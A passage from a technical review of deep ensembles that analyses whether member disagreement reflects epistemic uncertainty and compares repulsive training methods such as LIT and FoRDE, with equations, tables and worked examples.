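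| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The deep ensemble's disagreement was almost five times as high on the corrupted images as on the clean ones, and more than seven times as high on the house numbers. However, total entropy rose nearly as much. Disagreement made up 27% of the total on clean images, 30% on corrupted ones and 33% on house numbers, so most of the extra uncertainty came from individual members being less confident.

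This raises the question of whether disagreement adds anything to the members' own uncertainty. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, designed a test for it. They measured one distribution's uncertainty as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_{c} \mathrm{Var}_m\,[p_{m,c}]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} U(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}$$

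If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total uncertainty of 0.5 consists of 0.32 from disagreement and 0.18 from the members' own uncertainty.

If disagreement is a separate signal of unfamiliarity, it should be higher on shifted images than on familiar images with the same average member uncertainty. To test this, Abe and colleagues fitted two curves that predict disagreement from average member uncertainty, one for the familiar test images and one for the shifted ones, and compared the areas under them. They did this for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, using both the variance and the mutual information.

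The curves nearly coincided, with areas that differed by about 1% in the two main examples. These were a WideResNet ensemble tested on CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet, and an AlexNet ensemble tested on a newer collection of ImageNet photographs. For most other combinations, the difference was a few percent or statistically insignificant. Disagreement was higher on shifted images because individual members were uncertain about more of them.

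Some artificial corruptions produced exceptions. On images with the strongest Gaussian noise, for example, the members of one DenseNet ensemble disagreed considerably more than the curve predicted. Such increases were inconsistent across models and corruptions, and Abe and colleagues gave more weight to the natural shifts. The exceptions matter here because experiments on gradient diversity mostly use corrupted images.

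Abe and colleagues ran the same test on a toy problem using a Gaussian process, whose exact posterior has a closed form. They fitted it to 25 noisy points between 0 and 5. It passed the test, because its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where there were no data, than between 0 and 5, even at inputs with the same noise level. Abe and colleagues conclude that deep ensemble members should not be interpreted as true posterior samples.

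That comparison is not entirely fair to ensembles, because the Gaussian process's noise level is a known function that does not change where data is missing, while a classifier's entropy does. In the experiment by Zamyatin and colleagues, the average entropy of the deep ensemble's members was about 0.10 nats on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on SVHN, although SVHN's house numbers are not noisy examples of CIFAR-10 classes. Holding the members' average uncertainty fixed therefore also removes part of their response to unfamiliar images. The test is strong evidence that disagreement adds little to the members' own confidence, but it doesn't show that disagreement fails to respond to shift.

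The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and averaging the members' predictions lowers it at each input by exactly the variance between them. High disagreement therefore marks the inputs where averaging helps most. Abe and colleagues found that these are largely the inputs where a bigger network helps too. Across CIFAR-10 test images, the improvement over one ResNet-18 from using an ensemble of four had a correlation of 0.81 with the improvement from using a single wider network. The correlation was 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. Disagreement thus partly reflects what a small network fails to learn from the data but a larger network could learn without any new examples.

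### Using disagreement to detect unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis tested the ranking directly. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and mixed the familiar test images with images from nine other sources, including photographs of plants from iNaturalist. Every prediction on an image from outside the 200 classes is an error. (The ensemble also misclassified 16% of the familiar images, but this test counts them as familiar whether or not the prediction is right.)

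A detector flags an image as unfamiliar if its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. Xia and Bouganis set the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of one group of images correctly (the true-positive rate), and report how often it misclassifies the other group (the false-positive rate). A lower false-positive rate is better, and a score with no information would give 95%.

| Score | Average of nine sources | Classes similar to the 200 | iNaturalist |
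|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 62.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Average entropy of the members | 57.5% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 58.0% | 80.9% | 57.2% |
| Mutual information | 78.8% | 84.2% | 90.1% |
| Energy of a single network | 47.7% | 82.6% | 46.2% |
| Average energy of the members | 43.4% | 80.5% | 40.1% |

The energy score, $-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, is high when all the logits $z_k$ are low. Mutual information had the worst average of the six scores. On iNaturalist it was little better than guessing, and 31 percentage points worse than the entropy of a single network. The entropy of the averaged prediction includes disagreement, but on average it did no better than the members' average entropy, which excludes disagreement.

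Mutual information failed here largely because each member was uncertain about most unfamiliar images, as it should be. It is high only when the members' softmax probabilities confidently favour different classes, and members that are all uncertain cannot disagree strongly.

ImageNet-O supports this explanation. It consists of unfamiliar images that a trained network classified with high confidence, and it was the only source on which mutual information did best. Outputs without a fixed range also avoid this problem. A Q-network can estimate any reward, so uncertainty about an action does not force its estimate towards a common value, and the penalties in SAC-N and EDAC can rely on the spread between members' estimates.

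The ensemble still detected unfamiliar images better than a single network did. Xia and Bouganis suggest that this improvement comes from averaging the members' scores. Each member's entropy or energy is an imperfect indicator of unfamiliarity, but the errors differ between members, so averaging cancels some of them. If so, differences between members are useful even when the amount of disagreement on an image is a poor indicator of whether it is unfamiliar.

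### An ensemble whose starting weights set the estimate

Testing the size of the disagreement requires a problem with a known posterior. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a linear model with more features than training examples and noiseless labels. Each starting weight comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$. Gradient descent then reduces the squared error to zero.

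As in the two-feature example, training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. Let $P$ be the projection onto the remaining directions. A member that starts at $w_0$ ends at

$$w = P w_0 + w_{\text{fit}}$$

where $w_{\text{fit}}$ depends only on the data and is the same for every member. At a new input $x$, the members' predictions therefore differ only through $Pw_0$, and their variance is

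$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ensemble}}(x) = \alpha^2\,\|Px\|^2$$

Now suppose that a Bayesian analysis uses a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\tau$ for each weight. The data determine the weights completely in the directions they span and say nothing about the others, where the posterior is still the prior. The exact posterior variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{posterior}}(x) = \tau^2\,\|Px\|^2$$

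The ensemble variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. In the two-feature example, $\|Px\|^2$ is $(x_1-x_2)^2/2$, which equals 2 at (1, −1). With the same data, which every member fits perfectly, the ensemble variance at that point is 2 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.02 when $\alpha = 0.1$.

Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 members on problems with 60 features and 20 examples. The formula's median relative error was 1.9% as $\alpha$ varied by a factor of about 300. The ensemble variance matched the posterior variance only where $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

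Young concludes that disagreement tracks optimisation, not epistemic uncertainty. This is right about the size of the disagreement. But both formulas contain the factor $\|Px\|^2$, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as this posterior does, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Its disagreement is zero where the data determine the answer and grows in the directions that the data do not constrain.

Even the ranking of inputs by ensemble variance can be wrong if the prior gives the weights different variances. Suppose the first two features are always zero in the training data, and their weights have prior variances of 1 and 100. For inputs that use only these features, the posterior variance is $x_1^2 + 100x_2^2$, while the ensemble variance is $\alpha^2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. The ensemble variance is higher at (2, 0) than at (0, 1), but the posterior variance is 4 at (2, 0) and 100 at (0, 1).

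A linear model's input gradient is its weight vector, so a larger $\alpha$ in the example makes the members' gradients more different and their predictions more varied, without adding any information about the right function. A training term that pushes gradients apart could have the same effect, and its strength would then be another setting that changes how much the members disagree.

An ensemble can be made to sample from a posterior, but ordinary deep ensembles are trained without the two steps that Young says this requires: drawing the starting weights from the prior and anchoring training to those draws.

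### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

Young's other main example also concerns the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Someone tosses a coin and hides the result. Every training input is 0, and the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. At input 1, the label is positive with probability 0.9 if the coin landed heads and 0.1 if it landed tails. The training data contain no information about the coin, so the best prediction at input 1 is a 0.5 probability of a positive label.

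Knowing the coin would reduce the uncertainty about the label by 0.37 nats. An ensemble of posterior samples would give this value, since half of its members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1. But if networks train on many such problems, each with a new coin, predicting 0.5 gives the lowest average loss, so every member learns to predict 0.5. Young used this method to train ensembles of eight small networks. Their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value stayed at 0.37.

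This collapse applies most directly to models trained across many datasets. A deep ensemble trained once on one dataset is closer to the linear example, as Young acknowledges, so it need not collapse in this way.

If the label at input 1 always matches the coin, all the uncertainty about that label is mutual information, so the usual measure counts it as epistemic. A single label at input 1 would remove it, but no number of further examples at input 0 would reduce it, so whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect. Young therefore shows that epistemic uncertainty cannot both equal the mutual information and be the part that more training data of the same kind would remove.

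This argument is compatible with defining epistemic uncertainty as limited knowledge of the right function, but it undermines a common way to validate uncertainty estimates. Researchers often show that an estimate shrinks as the training set grows, but the correct value may stay constant or even rise. In one of Young's Gaussian process examples, the exact epistemic term rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the training set grew from 2 to 32 points.

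### Ensembles whose members barely disagree

The argument that members are free to differ on inputs away from the training data assumes that the training method can produce different functions. For graph neural networks, it often does not. These networks take a graph as input, such as a road network, and most compute each node's values partly from those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets, with ten runs for each.

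One task was to predict traffic speeds at unlabelled points of a road network. The trivial model in the table predicts the same Gaussian distribution everywhere. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Model | NLL | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial model | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
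| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the trivial model but had a much worse NLL because it was overconfident. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the training points. The Gaussian process correctly became more uncertain away from those points.

The ensembles did better on the other datasets but still gained little from disagreement. The likelihood they assigned to the correct labels was less than 1% higher than a single network's in classification, and typically about 5% higher in regression. The comparable figure in computer vision is roughly 20%. Vieira and colleagues found that leaving the disagreement out of the predicted variance had almost no effect on the NLL on two of the three main regression datasets, so the small gain came from more accurate average predictions.

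On a dataset split by how densely a node's neighbours connect to one another, the ensemble explained 36% of the variance in the shifted test nodes, compared with 60% without the shift. Its likelihood gain over a single network was still below 3% under the shift.

Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to smoothing. Let the energy of a set of predictions be the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring nodes. If every member fits the training labels exactly and the members' average energy is at most $\rho$, then

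$$\sum_{v} \mathrm{Var}_m\,[f_m(v)] \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where $E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that any exact fit can have, and $\lambda$ is small if some nodes connect poorly to the labelled ones. Members can disagree only by using energy beyond the minimum, and networks that average over neighbours tend to have little to spare. The bound covers predictions for nodes, not for whole graphs.

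Agreement of this kind can be justified. If traffic speeds vary smoothly along roads, the network structure adds information that the labels do not contain. But the Gaussian process also assumes smoothness, and its better NLL shows that much more uncertainty was appropriate on the road data.

BatchEnsemble restricts its members more directly. Member $i$ multiplies each entry of the shared weight matrix $W$ by the matching entry of $r_i s_i^\top$, where $r_i$ and $s_i$ are learned vectors, so a layer with a million weights may have only two thousand parameters specific to each member. In the experiment by Zamyatin and colleagues, its mutual information was four times as high on corrupted images as on clean ones, but at 0.008 nats it was still less than a twentieth of the deep ensemble's. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the members had weights with a cosine similarity of about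 1 and almost never chose different classes, even on pictures of clothing.

The original BatchEnsemble paper reported stronger results with larger networks and longer training, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. The original paper did not report how much the members disagreed, so it is unclear whether larger BatchEnsembles are more diverse.

Low disagreement between members can therefore mean either that the data determine the answer or that the method could hardly have produced a different one, and the disagreement value alone is not enough to tell which.

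### Better calibration under corruption

One argument for ensembles is that they are better calibrated than single networks on corrupted images. In the same CIFAR-10-C test, the deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.206 and a single network 0.323, although their accuracies were similar, at 57.5% and 55.8%. Şuteu and Şerban (2026) found the same advantage with vision transformers, a newer type of image network, in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*. The table gives the ECE in percent at the lowest and highest severity of corruption.

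| Test images | Single, severity 1 | Single, severity 5 | Ensemble, severity 1 | Ensemble, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 4.2 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 8.2 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 17.1 |

Disagreement contributes to this advantage. When members favour different classes, averaging lowers the prediction's confidence, which helps on corrupted images because single networks tend to be overconfident on them. The reduction is often too small, however. The ensemble's ECE more than tripled on CIFAR-100-C, and the ECE of an ensemble of WideResNets trained from scratch rose from 5.6% to 16.7% on the same test.

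Better calibration is indirect evidence that members disagree more where predictions are less reliable. It is little evidence that disagreement ranks individual inputs correctly, because ECE compares averages over groups of predictions, and it is no evidence of a match with a posterior. Abe and colleagues add that a better single network can often bring the same benefit. When they compared single networks and ensembles that scored equally on familiar images, the ensembles had no consistent advantage in accuracy, NLL or calibration on shifted images. They still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model, since it is not always easy to train a single network that performs as well.

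Şuteu and Şerban also show that good calibration under corruption does not guarantee good detection of unfamiliar images. In their method, the members share nearly all their weights and differ mainly in how strongly they scale each feature. The method's ECE stayed below 2% at every severity on ImageNet-C. But when unfamiliar images resembled the ImageNet classes, it gave an unfamiliar image higher uncertainty than a familiar one in 78.0% of pairs, compared with 79.0% for a single network and 80.2% for a deep ensemble.

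## Training ensembles to have different input gradients

Repulsion adds a term to ensemble training to push the members apart. The term can compare the members' weights, features, outputs or input gradients.

### Repelling weights, features or outputs

The most direct way to make ensemble members differ is to repel their weights. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, push each member's weight vector away from the others. But networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, or doubling a rectifier unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, leaves every output unchanged. Weight repulsion counts these changes as differences, even though the input gradients also stay the same.

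Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, add that random starting weights are normally enough to keep members out of the same local optimum. Neither random starting weights nor weight repulsion ensures that different optima give different functions.

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 still diversify weights or layers rather than input gradients. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews earlier work on input gradients but makes corresponding layers of different models orthogonal. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) studies members that share every layer except the last. Making their last-layer weights orthogonal only partly diversified their predictions. Adding a penalty on the predictions produced more variation, though still less than in a deep ensemble. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty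 Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), orthogonal initialization and an orthogonality penalty for the member-specific parameters had no benefit over initializing them with random signs.

Feature repulsion compares the values in a hidden layer. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, object that these values are not directly comparable between networks. Reordering the hidden units changes the list of features without changing the function.

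Output repulsion avoids both problems because it compares the functions themselves. Comparing them at every possible input is impossible, so D'Angelo and Fortuin use a batch of training inputs. On a toy regression problem, output repulsion came closer to a reference posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than weight repulsion or a plain deep ensemble did. But labelled training images usually have a clear right answer, so members can differ on them only if some become less accurate or less confident.

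Trinh and colleagues compared these methods on clean CIFAR-100 test images, using ten ResNet-18 networks per ensemble:

| What training pushes apart | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain deep ensemble) | 81.8% | 0.70 | 0.041 |
| Weights | 81.7% | 0.70 | 0.043 |
| Features | 82.1% | 0.75 | 0.072 |
| Outputs on training images | 80.1% | 0.76 | 0.042 |

Weight repulsion made almost no difference, and output repulsion cost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. Feature repulsion kept the accuracy but worsened the calibration.

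Steger and colleagues keep output repulsion but apply it to unlabeled inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, these can be images from another dataset, such as TinyImageNet. If no such dataset is available, one can cut the training images into patches and shuffle the patches, which destroys the shapes that the labels describe. This makes the networks disagree on the kinds of inputs the designer chooses, but the designer must guess in advance which unfamiliar inputs will matter.

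Input-gradient repulsion needs no extra inputs. In the two-feature example, the targets are 1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (−1, −1). Two members that both have the weights (0.5, 0.5) fit them exactly, and output repulsion at these points could only move a score off its target. Gradient repulsion can instead change the weights to

$$(0.5+a,\ 0.5-a) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.5-a,\ 0.5+a)$$

Both members still fit both training points exactly for any value of $a$. At the new input (1, −1), their scores are $2a$ and $-2a$. Members A and B from earlier correspond to $a = 0.5$.

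### Local independence training

LIT, which Ross and colleagues developed, turns their idea of local independence into a training loss. Let $x_g$ be the input within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ at which member $g$'s output is highest. Local independence at $x$ means that $f(x_g) = f(x)$ for every sufficiently small $\epsilon$. The average squared violation measures how far the two members are from independence:

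$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x_g)-f(x)\big)^2\right]$$

Finding $x_g$ exactly would take a separate search for every training example. But over a short distance, $g$ rises fastest along its own gradient, so $x_g$ is approximately $x + \epsilon\nabla g(x)$, up to a rescaling of $\epsilon$. A first-order Taylor expansion of $f$ then gives

$$f\big(x+\epsilon\nabla g(x)\big) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)$$

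This replaces the search with a dot product of two gradients. For the gradients (3, −1) and (1, 1), the dot product is 2, so a step with $\epsilon = 0.01$ raises $f$ by about 0.02.

Two members could reduce this product just by having shorter gradients. Dividing it by both lengths removes that option and turns it into the cosine, and Ross and colleagues found that this helped in practice. The complete loss for members with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ is

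$$\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(y\mid x,\theta_m)\big] \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell\neq m}\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2\big(\nabla f_\ell(x),\nabla f_m(x)\big)\big]$$

The first sum requires each member to predict the labels well on its own. The second penalises every pair whose gradients are not orthogonal, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. With two classes, $f$ is the log-odds, so the penalty does not depend on the labels and could also be computed on unlabelled inputs.

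For the two members above, the cosine is $(0.5-2a^2)/(0.5+2a^2)$. The squared cosine is 1 at $a=0$, falls to 0 at $a=0.5$, and rises again for larger $a$. LIT's best solution is therefore members A and B. (The mirror image at $a=-0.5$ swaps them.) At $a=0$ the penalty has no slope, so identical members would stay identical, and LIT still needs different starting weights to separate them.

At most $D$ nonzero gradients can be mutually orthogonal in $D$ dimensions, so no larger ensemble can bring the penalty to zero. We can calculate how much must remain. The matrix of all $M^2$ cosines has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to $M$, and at most $D$ of them are nonzero. Their squares therefore sum to at least $M^2/D$, and this sum equals the sum of all squared cosines. After removing the ones on the diagonal, the average squared cosine between different members is at least

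$$\frac{M-D}{D\,(M-1)} \qquad \text{for } M \ge D$$

Three members with two features cannot go below 0.25, while 13 members with eight features could reach about 0.05. The limit rules out exact orthogonality but still allows large differences.

The data often set a tighter limit, because every member must also fit the labels. Ross and colleagues point out that only one model is possible if the data completely determine the decision boundary. Their two-dimensional toy datasets supported exactly two models. For real data the number is usually unknown, and the best $\lambda$ depends on the size of the ensemble. In predicting hospital deaths from 1,000 intensive-care visits, an ensemble of two members with $\lambda = 1$ improved the predictions about as much as an ensemble of 13 with $\lambda \approx 0.005$.

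On the same hospital data, ordinary networks learned a slightly negative association between creatinine and death, which confused the two clinicians whom Ross and colleagues consulted, because high creatinine indicates kidney failure. Creatinine's overlap with two other kidney measures in the data, urea nitrogen and urine output, had hidden its role. In a pair of LIT networks, one member learned the expected positive association, and the two members largely divided the other main features between them.

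However, orthogonality does not guarantee such a clear division. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that many tiny entries can make two vectors orthogonal even if their large entries are the same. For example, two vectors could both have a first entry of 1, followed by 2,500 entries of 0.02 in one and −0.02 in the other. The large entries contribute 1 to the dot product and the small ones contribute −1, so the vectors are orthogonal. The paper's own orthogonality constraint left the members' internal representations about as similar as in ensembles with random starts, though the constraint may not have acted on input gradients.

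LIT took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training in Ross and colleagues' experiments and used more memory. Its penalty contains derivatives with respect to the input, which training must differentiate again with respect to the weights.

### A penalty against relying on the simplest feature

Teney and colleagues use a similar penalty for another purpose, to counter networks' tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels and ignore others that predict them equally well. If blue sky and the shape of a bird both predict the label "bird", the network may learn only the sky. New random seeds do not help much, since every network has the same tendency.

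Their method trains many classifiers together. At every training example, it computes the gradient of each classifier's highest score and adds the dot product of each pair of gradients to the loss. In most of their tests, the classifiers are small networks on top of one shared image network, and the gradients are with respect to that network's features instead of the pixels.

The main test used collages of four small pictures, one each from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the training collages, each picture predicts the binary label. Each of the four test sets keeps a different picture informative and randomises the other three, so a classifier that does not use the informative picture scores about 50%. Here the classifiers worked directly on the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each test set, averaged over five runs.

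| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 classifiers, different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 classifiers, gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 classifiers, gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 classifiers, gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only this picture informative in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

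Without the penalty, all 32 classifiers relied on the digit alone. With it, every run of 32 included classifiers for each of the four pictures, and a typical classifier did well on only one picture. This is strong evidence that pushing gradients apart can make networks learn different features. However, the test is very favourable to the method, because the four features occupy separate pixels, so classifiers that use different features automatically have orthogonal gradients.

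The gains on photographs were smaller. One test was to recognise activities in unusual places, such as climbing on ice after training on pictures of rock climbing. The penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers from 64.9% to 67.1%, but penalising only long gradients gave 67.0%. The dot product also falls when gradients become shorter, so some of the gain may come from shorter gradients rather than from diversity.

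In another test, the classifiers had to recognise objects in an artistic style that was missing from the training data. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%, although Teney and colleagues picked it by its test accuracy. To check that the gain was not luck, they tested the best classifier for one style on a separate photo collection. It scored 79.7 on a detection measure, compared with 74.6 without the penalty and 74.1 with the penalty on long gradients.

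Teney and colleagues want a varied collection of models so they can select one good one, and they stress that they are not building an ensemble. In the style test, averaging all 64 penalised classifiers gave 82.5%, slightly below the 82.9% a typical single classifier achieved. Members that rely on different features can help show where the data allow several answers, but their average can be worse than a well-chosen member.

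### The two forces in FoRDE

FoRDE takes its update rule from Wasserstein gradient descent, a method for moving a set of sample points towards a target distribution. Here each point is the weight vector $\theta_i$ of one member and the target is the posterior. The method reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the members and the posterior. This requires the density of the members at each point, which the method estimates by placing a smooth bump, the kernel $k$, around every member and adding up the bumps. Each step of size $\eta$ is then

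$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\Big(\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ln p(\theta_i\mid\mathcal{D})}_{\text{driving force}} \;-\; \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{M}k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}_{\text{repulsive force}}\Big)$$

The driving force moves a member towards weights that fit the data and have high prior probability. An ordinary deep ensemble has only this force. Subtracting the second term moves the member away from regions where the other members are crowded.

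D'Angelo and Fortuin derived this rule for ensembles and proved that the members' distribution approaches the posterior as their number grows to infinity. The proof requires the sum of kernels to approach the true density of the members. FoRDE keeps the update rule but replaces the weight kernel with one that compares input gradients. Two networks with different weights but the same input gradients are identical under that kernel, so the guarantee does not directly apply to FoRDE. Even if it did, a guarantee for infinitely many members would be of little use for an ensemble of ten.

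### How FoRDE compares gradients

For each training example, FoRDE computes the gradient of the correct class's output and divides it by its length, giving a unit vector $s_i$ for each member $i$. It then compares two members with a radial kernel, which depends only on a distance between the vectors:

$$\kappa(s_i,s_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{D_{ij}}{2h}\right), \qquad D_{ij} = (s_i-s_j)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s_i-s_j)$$

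The kernel is 1 for identical directions and falls towards 0 as they separate. Averaging it over the examples gives $k(\theta_i,\theta_j)$. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains squared lengthscales, which determine how much a difference in each direction counts. A short lengthscale means strong repulsion. If all lengthscales are 1, $D_{ij}$ is twice the cosine distance.

The main version takes the lengthscales from the data. Principal component analysis finds directions $u_1, \dots, u_D$ and the variance $v_d$ of the training images along each. FoRDE sets the squared lengthscale along $u_d$ to $1/v_d$, so that

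$$D_{ij} = \sum_{d} v_d\,\big(u_d\cdot(s_i-s_j)\big)^2$$

Repulsion is therefore strongest in the directions in which the images vary most. This addresses a problem with the plain cosine distance, which can be large because of differences in directions in which the images hardly vary.

The weighting also lets members increase their distance by relying more on high-variance directions. Suppose the images have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. Two opposite unit gradients have $D_{ij} = 400$ along the first direction and 4 along the second. Trinh and colleagues intend members to rely more on high-variance directions and expect this to help with corrupted images. Any improvement on those images may therefore come partly from which features the members use, and not only from the differences between them.

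Ignoring low-variance directions has a drawback, because the data constrain the members least in those directions. Members A and B of the two-feature example have a $D_{ij}$ of 0, just as their distance was 0 under the data covariance, so this version of FoRDE would not push them apart. Trinh and colleagues also tried equal lengthscales and a weighted average of both kinds, and a weighted average gave the best balance between performance on clean and corrupted images.

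The bandwidth $h$ sets the overall scale of the kernel. FoRDE uses a median rule, $h = \mathrm{med}/(2\ln M)$, where $\mathrm{med}$ is the median of the distances $D_{ij}$ at that example. Substituting it into the kernel gives

$$\kappa(s_i,s_j) = M^{-D_{ij}/\mathrm{med}}$$

In an ensemble of ten, a pair of members at the median distance has a kernel value of 0.1, a pair at half that distance has 0.32, and a pair at twice the distance has 0.01. Multiplying every distance by the same number does not change these values, so large variances do not make the kernel vanish, and FoRDE has no fixed level of diversity at which the repulsion stops.

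### The training loop and its cost

The algorithm listing in the FoRDE paper has a few slips. It prints $\Sigma$ where the definition has $\Sigma^{-1}$, its bandwidth formula produces the square of the kernel above, and it adds the gradient of the loss where the update needs that of the log-likelihood. With these corrected, each training step is as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples (128 in the CIFAR experiments).
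2. For every member and example, compute the input gradient of the correct class's output and scale it to length 1.
3. For every example, compute the distances between all pairs of members and set the bandwidth from their median.
4. Compute the kernel for each pair and average it over the batch.
5. For every member, differentiate the logarithm of its summed kernel values with respect to its weights. This gives the repulsion term.
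6. Subtract the repulsion term from the gradient of the log-likelihood, update the weights and apply weight decay, which shrinks them slightly.

As printed, the loop gives repulsion more weight than the Bayesian formula does. The formula's driving force sums the log-likelihood over all training examples, but the loop sums it over one batch and keeps the repulsion at full size. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 the repulsion is about 390 times too strong for a strict approximation of the posterior. The members' disagreement then depends partly on the batch size, which is another reason not to interpret it as a posterior's epistemic uncertainty.

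Trinh and colleagues measured training time on CIFAR-100 with ten ResNet-18 networks on one Nvidia A100 processor. One pass through the training data (an epoch) took about 101 seconds with their method, compared with 31 for a plain deep ensemble. At that rate, the 300 epochs they used take about 8.4 hours instead of 2.6. Each step needs an extra forward and backward pass for the input gradients, and another backward pass to differentiate the repulsion term.

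This is a larger increase than the 1.5 times for LIT, but Ross and colleagues measured that figure on small networks with one hidden layer, so the two are not directly comparable. Trinh and colleagues suggest computing the repulsion only every few epochs or on part of each batch. Both methods also have the practical drawback that all members must train together, whereas the members of a plain ensemble can train at different times or on separate machines.

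FoRDE needs as much computation per prediction as a plain ensemble of the same size. Training ten FoRDE members takes as long as training about 33 ordinary networks, but running all 33 would take more than three times as much computation per prediction.

### Repulsion strength and random priors

In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) object that repulsion, such as Teney and colleagues' penalty, can overpower the signal from the training data and leave ensemble members diverse but inaccurate. Their only evidence is a brief mention of early experiments, without figures, but we can see from the mathematics how this could happen.

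For the two members with weights $(0.5+a, 0.5-a)$ and $(0.5-a, 0.5+a)$, the dot product of the gradients is $0.5-2a^2$, which falls without limit as $a$ grows. The training error stays at zero, so nothing in the loss stops $a$ from growing, and the members' scores at (1, −1), $2a$ and $-2a$, can become arbitrarily far apart. FoRDE with equal lengthscales also rewards increasing $a$ here, but with diminishing returns, and its weight decay eventually stops the growth. In both cases, training settings determine how much the members disagree, as the size of the starting weights did in Young's linear model.

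LIT's penalty is bounded because a squared cosine lies between 0 and 1. At the best solution of the complete loss, the penalty can therefore raise the members' average training loss by at most $\lambda(M-1)$. For 13 members with $\lambda \approx 0.005$, this is about 0.06 nats, a small increase. For two members with $\lambda = 1$, the bound is 1 nat, which is too loose to be useful for two-class problems because it exceeds the loss from guessing. The actual increase may be zero if the data leave enough freedom, as in the two-feature example.

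The experiments by Ross and colleagues agree with this. LIT gave similar, diverse results over several orders of magnitude of $\lambda$. When the penalty became too strong for the hospital data, the accuracy of individual members declined gradually. Negative correlation learning had little effect over most of the range, worked in a narrow window, and then produced one member that always predicted survival and another that always predicted death. These results answer the objection well for small networks on tabular data, but they do not show that LIT is equally tolerant of the choice of $\lambda$ on large image networks. On the full set of more than a million hospital visits, validation consistently selected the weakest penalty tested, $\lambda = 0.0001$, so repulsion may help little when data are plentiful.

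Lee and colleagues prefer random prior functions. Each member is the sum of two networks, one trainable and one with random weights that never change:

$$f_i(x) = f_i^{\text{trained}}(x) + f_i^{\text{prior}}(x)$$

With randomized prior functions, each ensemble member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed, randomly initialized prior network. Training fits this sum to the labels, so the trained network has to offset the prior's output at the training inputs but not elsewhere, and the members can still make different predictions away from the training data. A constant called the prior scale multiplies the prior's output and controls how diverse the members are. The loss has no term that compares members, such as a penalty on similar input gradients, so training doesn't need second derivatives.

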